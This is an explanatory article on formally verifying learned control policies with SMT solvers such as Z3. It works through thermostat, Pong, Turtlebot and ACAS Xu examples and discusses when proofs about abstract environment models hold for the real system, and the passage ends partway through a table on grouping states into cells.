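# Verifying learned agents with SMT solvers when the environment model is only approximate

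## What is being checked, and what does an SMT solver do?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, instead of running it many times and watching for failures. Engineers have applied it to computer chips and software for decades, and researchers now also apply it to agents trained by machine learning, such as the controllers of robots, vehicles or heating systems. These proofs often use a satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a logical formula true.

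An SMT solver works only on formulas, so someone must first write the agent, its environment and the requirement as a formula. Any proof is then about that formula. The agent is usually easier to describe exactly than the environment, because a trained controller is already a mathematical function, whereas a formula for a room, a road or a robot arm nearly always simplifies it. How far the proof applies to the real environment depends on how the simplified version relates to it.

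### The agent and its environment

At each moment the environment is in some *state*, such as the temperature of a room or the position and speed of a car. The agent picks an *action*, such as switching on a heater or braking, and the environment moves to a next state. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that produces most such agents, a training program lets the agent act, gives the results a numerical reward and adjusts the policy to increase that reward. The policy is often a neural network, but it can also be a decision tree or a short list of rules. A run of the agent produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on.

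The *real dynamics* are the way the actual environment moves from one state to the next after an action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) follows the usual convention of writing the dynamics as a function that gives a probability to every combination of state, action and next state. An agent can learn from the results of its actions without anyone knowing this function, but a solver needs an *abstract model*, which is a simplified description of the dynamics in logical formulas. The abstract model determines a *transition relation*, the set of all triples (state, action, next state) that the model allows. The proof assumes that a step cannot happen if its triple is missing from this set.

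The requirement is typically a *safety property*, which says that the agent never reaches an unsafe state. Marzari and colleagues state this as a condition on whole trajectories, where for every permitted start state s₀ and every time t ≥ 0, the state sₜ must lie outside the unsafe set.

A weaker kind of check needs no model of the environment. In an example from the same survey, a robot reads distances from a laser scanner and chooses between forward, left and right. It must never choose forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. A verifier can check this by examining only the policy, over all sensor readings close to the one being checked. Marzari and colleagues report that tools for such single-decision checks are the most mature in the field. But a policy can pass at every step and the robot can still crash, because small errors add up over a long run and the policy's actions determine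 which states it meets next. Proving that the robot never collides therefore requires a model of how it moves.

### Satisfiability

The simplest formulas solvers handle contain only Boolean variables, which are either true or false, combined using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). A formula is *satisfiable* if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. For example, ¬p ∧ (p ∨ q) is satisfiable because it is true when p is false and q is true. Adding "∧ ¬q" makes it unsatisfiable.

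Deciding this question is the SAT problem. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, and no known method avoids exponential effort in the worst case. In practice SAT solvers do far better. De Moura and Bjørner (2011) wrote in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that solvers of that time could handle hundreds of thousands of variables. Most SAT solvers are based on DPLL, a procedure from the early 1960s named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. DPLL picks a variable and guesses its value. It then works out which other values must follow, since if every part of an "or" except one is false, the remaining part must be true. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the procedure goes back and tries the other value. If no untried guesses remain, the formula is unsatisfiable.

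Temperatures and speeds are hard to represent with variables that can only be true or false. An SMT solver accepts formulas whose basic statements, or *atoms*, can be about other objects such as numbers, for example x ≥ 18 or x + y < 0. A *theory* fixes what the symbols in those atoms mean. The solver looks for values that make the formula true under that meaning, which is why the problem is called "satisfiability modulo theories" (SMT).

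Whether a formula has a solution can depend on the theory used to interpret it. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a beginners' tutorial by Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), opens with a puzzle. In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. The solver is given the equations a + 10 = 2b and b + 22 = 2a, and returns a = 18 and b = 14. An exercise in the tutorial replaces 22 with 20, so the equations imply 3b = 40. The formula then has no solution over the integers, but it has one over the real numbers, with b = 40/3.

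In software verification, choosing the wrong theory can hide a bug. A program that searches a sorted list repeatedly computes the midpoint between two positions by adding them and halving the sum. In ordinary arithmetic, the midpoint always falls inside the list. On a computer that stores integers in 32 bits, sums above 2³¹ − 1 wrap around to negative numbers, so two positions of 2³⁰ each add up to −2³¹ and the program reads from a negative position. De Moura and Bjørner use this bug to argue for a theory of fixed-width machine integers, which exposes it. A proof in the theory of ordinary integers would be mathematically correct but would not apply to the computer running the program.

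### How the solver combines logic and arithmetic

An SMT solver divides the work between a Boolean search and a *theory solver*, for instance one for arithmetic. The search handles the "and", "or" and "not" and proposes a combination of atoms. The theory solver either accepts the combination or refutes it. This arrangement has the name DPLL(T), with T standing for the theory. A small formula from the 2011 article is enough to show all of it:

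¬(a ≥ 3) ∧ (a ≥ 3 ∨ a ≥ 5)

1. The solver replaces each atom with a Boolean variable, p₁ for a ≥ 3 and p₂ for a ≥ 5. The formula becomes ¬p₁ ∧ (p₁ ∨ p₂), with no arithmetic left in it.
2. The Boolean search finds an assignment that works: p₁ false, p₂ true.
3. The arithmetic solver translates this back. If p₁ is false, then a is less than 3. If p₂ is true, then a is at least 5. No number does both, so the arithmetic solver rejects the combination.
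4. The solver records the reason as a new clause, p₁ ∨ ¬p₂. In words: either a is at least 3, or a is not at least 5. This holds for every number, so adding it to the formula removes no genuine solution. De Moura and Bjørner call such a clause a theory lemma.
5. The Boolean search runs again. The first part of the formula forces p₁ to be false, the second part then forces p₂ to be true, and the lemma forces p₂ to be false. No assignment is left, and the original formula is unsatisfiable.

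If the last atom had been a ≥ 1 instead of a ≥ 5, the arithmetic solver would have accepted the first proposal and returned a solution such as a = 2. This exchange always ends because a formula has finitely many atoms, which can produce only finitely many lemmas.

Current solvers refine the scheme without changing its logic. They check partial assignments with the theory solver, which lets them abandon branches that cannot succeed early, and they learn a clause from each contradiction to avoid repeating it. *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, describes this version, CDCL(T), as the default engine of the solver Z3. CDCL stands for "conflict-driven clause learning". *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*, by Bjørner and Nachmanson, explains how Z3 handles linear inequalities. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable and uses the simplex method,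 a standard optimization algorithm, to check whether any point satisfies all the bounds and equations.

### Sat, unsat, and why one asks for a violation

If a satisfying assignment exists, the solver returns *sat* and can print the assignment. If none exists, it returns *unsat*. Solver manuals call a satisfying assignment a "model", which is different from the abstract model of an environment.

A sat verdict comes with one example, which anybody can check by substitution. An unsat verdict is stronger because it covers every possible assignment, including infinitely many real numbers that testing could never exhaust. A safety property is a claim about every case, so the question has to be phrased so that the desired answer is unsat. Barrett and colleagues explain that one can check whether a conclusion follows from some assumptions by asserting the assumptions together with the *negation*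 of the conclusion. If the solver returns unsat, the assumptions cannot hold while the conclusion fails, which proves that the conclusion follows.

For an agent, the assumptions are the policy and the abstract model, and the negated conclusion is "the agent reaches a bad state". The solver therefore searches for a violation and returns unsat if the formula allows none. If it returns sat, the assignment identifies the state, the action and the bad next state, which makes even a failed proof attempt useful to a developer.

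Z3 may also return a third answer, *unknown*, when it cannot determine whether the formula is satisfiable. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle every logical question of this kind, so every solver will fail to answer some of them. Complete procedures exist for linear inequalities over the real numbers and for polynomials over the reals, though polynomials take more computation. Formulas with sines and similar functions are undecidable in general, and these functions are common in the physics of an aircraft or a swinging pole. This is one reason people simplify when they write abstract models.

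### Z3

Z3 is one of the most widely used SMT solvers. Nikolaj Bjørner and Leonardo de Moura began work on it at Microsoft in 2006. In Microsoft Research's *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover*, they say that two uses shaped its design, program verification and dynamic symbolic execution. Dynamic symbolic execution is a testing technique that turns a program's path into a formula and solves it to find inputs that lead down a different path. Slides by de Moura, Bjørner and Wintersteiger (2016) date the first version to 2007 and list Microsoft's own verification and testing tools as the first clients. Microsoft released the source code in 2015 and still maintains it, with a new version released in November 2026.

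*The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines a common input language for SMT solvers. Z3 accepts this language, so a user can run the same query on another solver, such as cvc5, with little or no rewriting.

### A thermostat

A thermostat is one of the simplest agents, so all of this can be done by hand. The state is the room temperature x in degrees Celsius, and the two actions are heat and off. Suppose the trained policy chooses heat if x is below 20 and off otherwise. A real training run might produce a neural network with the same behaviour, which would take more work to translate into a formula.

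In the abstract model, one step of heating raises the temperature x by exactly one degree, so the next temperature is x′ = x + 1. One step with the heater off lowers it by exactly one degree, so x′ = x − 1. The transition relation consists of the triples (x, heat, x + 1) and (x, off, x − 1) for every temperature x. The safety property is that 18 ≤ x ≤ 22 at every step. If the temperature starts at 18.2, the policy and the model together produce the temperatures 19.2, 20.2, 19.2, 20.2 and so on.

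One trajectory proves little, so we consider every temperature in the range at once. If x is at least 18 and below 20, the policy heats, and x′ is at least 19 and below 21. If x is between 20 and 22 inclusive, the policy switches off, and x′ is between 19 and 21. Either way, the next temperature is inside the range.

A solver gets to the same result by looking for an exception. The query states that x is in the range, that x′ follows from the policy and the model, and that x′ is outside the range:

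18 ≤ x ≤ 22 ∧ ((x < 20 ∧ x′ = x + 1) ∨ (x ≥ 20 ∧ x′ = x − 1)) ∧ (x′ < 18 ∨ x′ > 22)

The two "or"s leave four combinations for the Boolean search to propose, and arithmetic refutes each one.

| Policy and model | Violation | Would require | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 20, x′ = x + 1 | x′ < 18 | x < 17 | x ≥ 18 |
| x < 20, x′ = x + 1 | x′ > 22 | x > 21 | x < 20 |
| x ≥ 20, x′ = x − 1 | x′ < 18 | x < 19 | x ≥ 20 |
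| x ≥ 20, x′ = x − 1 | x′ > 22 | x > 23 | x ≤ 22 |

The solver returns unsat. If training had instead produced the worse policy "heat if x is below 22", the solver would return sat with an assignment such as x = 21.5 and x′ = 22.5.

The query covers a single step, but the conclusion extends to any number of steps. If the room starts in the range, it is still in the range after one step, and the same argument applies to every later step. An *inductive invariant* is a set of states that contains every start state and that no allowed step leaves. The range from 18 to 22 is an inductive invariant for this thermostat, provided the room starts there.

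The solver's proof is about the formulas x + 1 and x − 1, which no room follows exactly. The same heater might add 0.7 degrees on a freezing night and 1.4 on a sunny afternoon, and a room with the heater off cools faster when the air outside is colder. Real agents face the same problem on a larger scale. Marzari and colleagues observe that most verification methods assume the dynamics are known or closely approximated, whereas deployed systems encounter disturbances, mismatched models and changing conditions. Suppose someone opens a window when the thermostat reads 18.1, and the room cools to 17.8 with the heater running. The temperature has left the permitted range, but the proof is still correct. The transition relation did not include the triple (18.1, heat, 17.8), so the query did not cover it.

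## How do a policy and its environment become a solver query?

The thermostat query joined three parts with "and": what the policy does, how the room responds, and what would count as a violation. A query about a robot or an aircraft has the same parts, but each takes more work to write. The policy may be a neural network with thousands of weights, and the environment may follow different rules in different regions. Whoever writes the query also has to decide how many steps it covers, which determines whether an unsat verdict applies to one decision, a fixed number of steps or a run of any length.

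### The policy

A *decision tree* is a policy made of threshold tests. At each node the agent compares one observed number with a fixed threshold and goes left or right depending on the result, until it arrives at a leaf that specifies an action. Suppose a thermostat also measures the outdoor temperature u. It is off whenever the room is at 20 degrees or more, and in a colder room it heats only if u is below 15. This tree has three leaves, and so does its formula:

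(x ≥ 20 ∧ a = off) ∨ (x < 20 ∧ u < 15 ∧ a = heat) ∨ (x < 20 ∧ u ≥ 15 ∧ a = off)

Each bracket lists the tests on the path to one leaf, together with the action at that leaf. The formula describes the tree exactly and contains only linear inequalities, which solvers handle well.

A neural network passes its input through layers of *neurons*. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. After training the weights are constants, so the weighted sum is a linear equation. The function is often the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If z is the weighted sum and h the neuron's output, then h = max(0, z), and an "or" of two linear cases expresses this:

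(z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ h = 0)

The neuron is *active* in the first case and *inactive* in the second. The thermostat from the previous section needs only one such neuron, with z = 20 − x, and heats when h > 0. Larger networks usually output one score per action, and the policy takes the highest-scoring action. "The robot goes forward" then becomes two inequalities, forward score ≥ left score and forward score ≥ right score.

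Some policies contain functions that a solver like Z3 handles badly, but algebra can sometimes remove them. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) trains policies that consist of several small decision trees and a rule for choosing among them. The rule gives each tree a linear score, takes the exponential of each score, divides by the sum of the exponentials and uses the tree with the largest result. Exponentials would make the formula prohibitively complex. But both the exponential and the division preserve the order of the scores, so a formula that compares the linear scores directly always chooses the same tree and is still exact.

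### The environment and the violation

The transition relation takes the same form as the policy, a list of cases joined by "or". *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives one for a simplified version of the video game Pong. A ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom to keep it in play. Five numbers describe the state: the ball's position (x, y), its velocity (vₓ, v_y) and the paddle's position x_p. In open space the ball moves in a straight line, and at a wall one component of its velocity changes sign. The states therefore divide into regions bounded by linear inequalities, and within each region the next state s′ is a linear function of the current state s. Each region becomes one case, which states that s lies in the region and that s′ is the result of applying the region's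 function to s.

A violation occurs when the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. If L is half the paddle's length, the formula for this is y = 0 ∧ (x ≤ x_p − L ∨ x ≥ x_p + L).

Writing the transition relation is harder for a robot in an unfamiliar building, because nobody can predict what its sensors will read after it moves. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) models the robot's turns without a map. The robot, a small wheeled Turtlebot, measures distances with seven laser beams spaced 30 degrees apart and turns on the spot in steps of 30 degrees. If the readings from left to right are l₁, …, l₇ and the robot turns right, the next readings are l₂, …, l₇, l₈. The first six are old readings shifted by one beam, and only l₈ is new. This relation holds in any building where nothing else moves, but it covers only turns, because a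 forward step changes all seven distances in ways that depend on the surroundings.

### One decision, k steps, or any number of steps

Let step(s, s′) mean that the policy picks some action a in state s and the model allows the triple (s, a, s′). Three kinds of query are common.

| Query | Formula | What unsat proves |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | P(s) ∧ a = policy(s) ∧ Wrong(a) | In every state that satisfies P, the policy avoids the wrong action |
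| k unrolled steps | Init(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)) | No run of the model reaches a bad state within k steps of the start |
| Inductive step | Inv(s) ∧ step(s, s′) ∧ ¬Inv(s′) | No step of the model leaves the set Inv, however long the run |

The one-decision query needs no model of the environment, so errors in such a model cannot affect it, but its result does not cover trajectories. Amir and colleagues used such queries to check whether a Turtlebot would ever drive into an obstacle that its sensors could detect while it had room to turn away. The solver found that 752 of the 780 neural-network policies they tested could drive the robot into such an obstacle, although all 780 had succeeded in at least 96% of attempts during training. A search that adjusts the inputs step by step towards a failure takes less computation, but it found only 1,421 of the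 2,126 violations that the solver found, and it can never show that a policy has none. These queries do use a little knowledge of the environment, through P, because someone has to work out from the robot's shape and step length how close an obstacle must be for a forward move to hit it.

The *unrolled* query includes a separate copy of the policy and the transition relation for each step up to k, so it can't detect violations after step k. For example, a faulty thermostat always heats a room that starts at exactly 20 degrees and must stay between 18 and 22. The temperature rises to 21, 22 and then 23 over the first three steps. With k = 2 the solver returns unsat (no violation), and with k = 3 it returns sat (a violation exists).

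Queries over longer horizons also take longer to solve. Each Turtlebot policy has two layers of 16 ReLU neurons, so one decision involves 32 active-or-inactive choices and twelve decisions in a row involve 384. Amir and colleagues checked whether a robot could get stuck turning on the spot, either by alternating between left and right, which repeats every two steps, or by turning in a full circle, which takes twelve. One-step queries usually finished within seconds, two-step queries within minutes, and twelve-step queries within hours. Nearly three in ten of the twelve-step queries reached the 12-hour limit without an answer. Only two of the 780 policies passed every check for collisions and loops.

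The thermostat proof in the previous section was inductive, so checking one step covered runs of any length. In general, such a proof also needs two more queries, one to confirm that every start state is in Inv and one to confirm that no bad state is. Finding a suitable set is the hard part, because the solver only checks the set it is given. Suppose the trained thermostat heats below 20 degrees, is off from 20 to 21.5, and heats again above 21.5. The room starts between 19 and 21. If we try the permitted range of 18 to 22 as Inv, the solver returns sat with a step from 21.8 to 22.8. But the room never reaches 21.8, because from any temperature between 19 and 21 the next one is also between 19 and 21. With that narrower range as Inv, the solver returns unsat.

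A sat verdict on an inductive query can mean that the policy is unsafe or that the proposed set was a poor choice. The same verdict on an unrolled query is less ambiguous because the run it describes begins in a real start state and takes only steps the model allows.

### VIPER: proofs about decision trees

Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that were good at a task and easy to verify. Neural networks often learn well, but proving properties of them takes a lot of computation. Decision trees are easy to encode but hard to train directly with reinforcement learning. On *cart-pole*, a standard test in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright, an earlier tree-learning method scored about 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs.

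The VIPER algorithm first trains a network and then copies its behaviour into a decision tree. It records the states that occur while the network runs in the environment, labels each with the network's action, and fits a tree to these examples. This tree makes mistakes that lead to states the network never visited. In each later round, VIPER therefore runs the latest tree, labels the new states with the actions the network would take, and fits another tree to all the examples collected so far. After a set number of rounds, it returns the best tree.

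VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. In Pong, almost any move is fine while the ball is far away, but a wrong move just before it arrives loses the point. This weighting keeps the trees small. To get a perfect score on Atari Pong, VIPER needed a 769-node tree, while the method it builds on needed 7,967 nodes.

For the simplified Pong, the algorithm produced a tree with only 31 nodes. In all 50 test games, the tree reached the maximum of 250 time steps without missing the ball. Bastani and colleagues then used Z3 to look for a way to make it lose.

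The proof combines unrolling with induction. The screen is 20 units high, and the ball's vertical speed is at least 1 unit per step. A ball that starts in the upper half must be back there within 2 × 20 / 1 = 40 steps, unless the paddle misses it. The query unrolls the system for 40 steps, and the solver searches for a starting position in the upper half from which the ball does not return in that time. If none exists, the ball always comes back to the upper half, where the same result applies again, so the game never ends.

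Z3 returned sat because, when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Fifty perfect games had not revealed this failure. The original network did not fail from that position, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not tell whether it failed from others.

They repaired the problem in two ways. In the first, they used the counterexample to find a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a node at the top of the tree to choose a safer one there. In the second, they kept the tree and made the paddle one unit longer, which raised L from 4 to 9/2. Z3 returned unsat after either repair, and each check took just under five seconds. The second repair changes the game rather than the policy, so its proof is useful only if the real paddle can be lengthened too.

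Bastani and colleagues could not do the same for Atari Pong because they had no model of its dynamics to put into a query. They instead checked *robustness*, a property of a single decision that measures how far the observed state can change before the tree picks a different action. For a tree, this reduces to a small optimization problem for each leaf, and solving these took under 3 seconds for each of five randomly chosen states. They also trained a neural-network policy and ran Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, on the same five states. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

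Cart-pole falls between the two games because its equations of motion are known but nonlinear. Bastani and colleagues replaced them with a linear approximation, which is good while the pole is nearly upright, but a proof based on it does not strictly apply to the cart itself. They also limited the query to ten steps, although a full test run lasts 200. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for those ten steps from any start in which all four state variables lie within 0.05 of zero. Vasic and colleagues repeated this check, with the same approximation and number of steps, for policies that combine several trees. Policies with two trees took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds, and some with eight took up to 336. None of these proofs uses an invariant, so they do not show that the pole stays up beyond the tenth step. For a different tree, trained to balance the pole without driving the cart to the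 right, Bastani and colleagues found a region of states from which the cart and pole always settle back to upright. That proof used a polynomial approximation of the motion and an optimization method instead of Z3.

### Why neural networks need their own solvers

Z3 can decide any query about a ReLU network given enough time, because the formula contains only linear arithmetic and "or". The difficulty is the number of cases, since a network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

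Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Reluplex* with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, takes five numbers about the two aircraft as input, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Katz and colleagues gave several solvers eight simple queries about these networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Z3 and CVC4 (the predecessor of cvc5) solved none, two other SMT solvers solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, solved three. All eight queries had solutions, so the solvers only needed to find an example for each, not rule out every case.

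Katz and colleagues also proved that checking ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed solution is quick to verify, here by running the network on the proposed input, but that finding one is as hard as solving SAT. The proof turns a Boolean formula into a network. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that ¬r becomes 1 − r. The clause p ∨ q ∨ ¬r then becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

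This expression is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute it with one ReLU neuron and add up the results for all the clauses. If there are n clauses, the network can output n exactly when the Boolean formula is satisfiable. This requires every input to be exactly 0 or 1, which the query can enforce with one more neuron per input by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero. For x between 0 and 1, that expression is zero only at the two ends. A method that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every SAT problem, and nobody knows such a method.

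Worst cases may not be typical, and Reluplex does much better than trying every combination. It extends the simplex method, which Z3 also uses for linear inequalities, by treating ReLU as a basic relation between two variables instead of an "or". During the search, it lets a neuron's input and output violate this relation and corrects them later.

For example, suppose a network has one input x, two hidden neurons, and the output max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The query is whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5 and raises the first neuron's output to match. That neuron now has input 0 and output 0.5, which violates the ReLU constraint, so the algorithm raises its input to 0.5 too. This input equals x, so x also becomes 0.5, and the second neuron's input becomes −0.5,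 for which its output of 0 is correct. All the constraints now hold, and the algorithm returns sat without considering the active and inactive cases separately.

Reluplex splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case for a neuron only after correcting that neuron five times. It also tightens the bounds on each variable as it runs. If the bounds show that a neuron's input must be positive, the neuron is active and needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

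Reluplex solved each of the eight queries in 2 to 93 seconds, but harder ones took much longer. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruding aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours altogether and timed out on four more. It also proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead within a specified range of positions and speeds, which took about 11 minutes per network.

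Each of these properties covers a single decision, so they do not show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. Showing that would require a model of how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with existing work on that question.

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex and has since replaced much of it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that still splits cases as DPLL(T) does but searches differently within each case. It sums how far the neurons are from obeying the ReLU rule, tries to reduce that total to zero, and splits on the neuron that contributes most. Marabou reads a trained network from a file, so a user only has to write the constraints on inputs and outputs. It also accepts other hand-written constraints, so a user can add a transition relation or several copies of a policy. It came second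 in the field's annual competition in 2023.

### What was within reach in 2025 and 2026

Most of the leading tools now rely on *bound propagation*. They take a range for each input and compute, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. If the range for the final output excludes a violation, the property holds, without the tool having to examine any cases. But the ranges may be too wide. For the small network above, with x between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation bounds the sum by 2, although it never exceeds 1. Splitting the input range at zero fixes this, because one neuron is then inactive in each half. Tools that combine bounds with splitting are still exact if they split far enough.

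Marzari and colleagues compared tools on queries about a single decision. On ACAS Xu, many tools performed about equally well. On policies for cart-pole and other control tasks, tools based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew. Some tools solve the harder problem of finding every input that leads to an unsafe action, instead of just one. On a second collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find them all, while an approximate method covered about 91% of the unsafe inputs in 12.8 seconds.

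The annual competition gives the best picture of the problem sizes that researchers now attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists thirteen tools and 3,618 queries about 553 networks for July 2026. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

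α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting and runs on graphics processors, won. A Stony Brook University team came second with a verifier it built in two months using the coding agent Claude Code. NeuralSAT came fourth. It follows the same DPLL(T) scheme as Z3, but its theory solver is specific to neural networks. Marabou did not take part.

| Problem set (2026) | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit per query |
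|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | under 30 seconds |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 1.5 minutes |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | about 2 minutes |
| TinyImageNet (image recognition) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| VGG16 (image recognition) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes |

The last column shows how much time a tool had, not how many queries it solved. The largest networks in the table also have the narrowest queries. A VGG16 query covers only whether small changes to the pixels of one picture can change its label, while an ACAS Xu query may cover a whole range of distances, angles and speeds.

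The two smallest problem sets come closest to proofs about trajectories. In the quadrotor problems, a network computes a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number V to each state. If V decreases at every step, the quadrotor can never leave the set of states where V is below some limit, so that set is an inductive invariant. Checking that V decreases is a one-step query. Marzari and colleagues caution that learned certificates like this still leave a proof to do, because someone has to verify the certificate itself. They also found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification of learned policies.

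The first version of the competition's file format could not express a property that applies the same network several times, as an unrolled query does. People who proposed problems sometimes worked around this by building the missing parts into the network itself. Version 2.0, released in 2026, removes the restriction. The α,β-CROWN team made a related simplification for the quadrotor. Because its equations of motion contain sines and cosines, the team trained a small ReLU network to imitate them and used that network as the transition relation. A proof of stability then holds for a quadrotor that moves exactly as this second network predicts.

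## When does a proof about an abstract model hold for the real system?

A solver's proof about a model also holds for the real system if the model allows every step the real system can take. Such a model is an *over-approximation*. It may also allow steps that never occur in the real system, which can make a proof fail but cannot make a successful proof wrong.

The thermostat model from the first section allows only one next temperature for each temperature and action. In any actual room, the same temperature and action can lead to different next temperatures, so the model is not an over-approximation of the room.

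### The central theorem

Let Inv be a set of states and M the model's transition relation. Suppose that four conditions hold:

1. Every real start state is in Inv.
2. No state in Inv is bad.
3. If the real system is in a state s in Inv and the agent takes the policy's action a, then the next state s′ satisfies (s, a, s′) ∈ M.
4. If s is in Inv, a is the policy's action in s, and (s, a, s′) ∈ M, then s′ is in Inv.

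Then the real system never reaches a bad state.

To prove this, take any real run s₀, s₁, s₂, … By condition 1, s₀ is in Inv. If sₜ is in Inv, then the model allows the real step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ by condition 3, and no step the model allows leaves Inv by condition 4, so sₜ₊₁ is in Inv. By induction, every state of the run is in Inv, so by condition 2 none of them is bad.

A solver can check conditions 2 and 4 because they involve only formulas. Condition 3 links the proof to the real dynamics, but it applies only to states in Inv and the actions the policy picks there. The thermostat model can therefore be wrong about a room at 35 degrees, or about heating a room that is already at 21, without affecting the proof.

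The same argument works for an unrolled query. Suppose the model allows every real step from every state it can reach in fewer than k steps. Then every real run of k steps is also a run of the model, so an unsat result means that no such run reaches a bad state.

A sat verdict on the model does not necessarily hold for the real system, because the violation may use a step that the model allows but the real system never takes. Such a violation is called a *spurious counterexample*.

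### What a solver can check, and what it cannot

Engineers often write a detailed formula first and then simplify it. A solver can check that the simpler formula covers the detailed one. Suppose that in each step a room loses 5% of the difference between its temperature x and the outdoor temperature u, and that the heater adds 2 degrees:

- heat: x′ = x + 2 − 0.05(x − u)
- off: x′ = x − 0.05(x − u)

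If x is between 18 and 22 and u is between −10 and 10, the loss is between 0.4 and 1.6 degrees. A coarser model can therefore leave out u. It allows heating to raise the temperature by any amount from 0.4 to 1.6 degrees, and allows the same range of drops when the heater is off. To check the heating case, we ask for a step that the detailed formula allows and the coarser one does not:

18 ≤ x ≤ 22 ∧ −10 ≤ u ≤ 10 ∧ x′ = x + 2 − 0.05(x − u) ∧ (x′ < x + 0.4 ∨ x′ > x + 1.6)

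The solver returns unsat, and a similar query settles the other case. The range from 18 to 22 is still an inductive invariant of the coarser model, because heating from below 20 and cooling from 20 or above both lead to temperatures between 18.4 and 21.6. By the theorem, the detailed model also stays in the range.

A query only compares formulas with each other, so it cannot check that the detailed formula covers the real room. Someone has to argue from physics and measurements that the room loses 5% of the difference, that the heater works, that the outdoor temperature stays within its limits and that the windows are shut. Neither of these models allows the temperature drop that the open window caused in the first section.

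Research papers usually assume that the dynamics are known. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) and *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) both do this. The assumption is harmless for a puzzle, because its rules define the environment completely, but for a robot it can be the weakest part of the argument.

### Grouping states into cells

A model can also be coarser because it has fewer states. We can divide the thermostat's temperatures into ranges, or *cells*, and treat each cell as one state. *Existential abstraction* draws an arrow from cell A to cell B if at least one state in A can step to a state in B, even if every other state in A goes elsewhere.

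The theorem needs a small extension here because the real system and the model no longer have the same states. A *simulation relation* pairs states of the system with states of the model. It must pair each start state of the system with a start state of the model. If it pairs s with c and the system can step from s to s′, the model must be able to step from c to some c′ that is paired with s′. Each run of the system then has a matching run in the model, by the same induction as before. If we count a model state as bad whenever one of its partners is bad, the system is safe whenever the model is. In existential abstraction, each state's partner is the cell that contains it, and the arrows between cells guarantee the matching step.

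The original thermostat warms the room by one degree when the temperature is below 20 and cools it by one degree otherwise. The room starts at exactly 20, and we want to prove that its temperature never falls below 18.5. This is true in the model, where the temperature alternates between 20 and 19.

We first try two cells, [18, 20) and [20, 22], where a round bracket means that the cell excludes that endpoint. For the arrow from the upper cell to the lower one, the query is

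20 ≤ x ≤ 22 ∧ x′ = x − 1 ∧ 18 ≤ x′ < 20

and the solver returns sat, for example with x = 20.5 and x′ = 19.5. So the abstract model can move from the start cell to [18, 20). That cell contains temperatures below 18.5, and the proof fails. The counterexample is spurious, because a room that cools from 20 or above never lands below 19. But the two-cell model records only which cell the room is in, and 19.5 and 18.2 are in the same one.

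Splitting the cells at 19 and 21 gives a more precise model.

| Cell | Action | Next temperatures | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| [18, 19) | heat | [19, 20) | [19, 20) |
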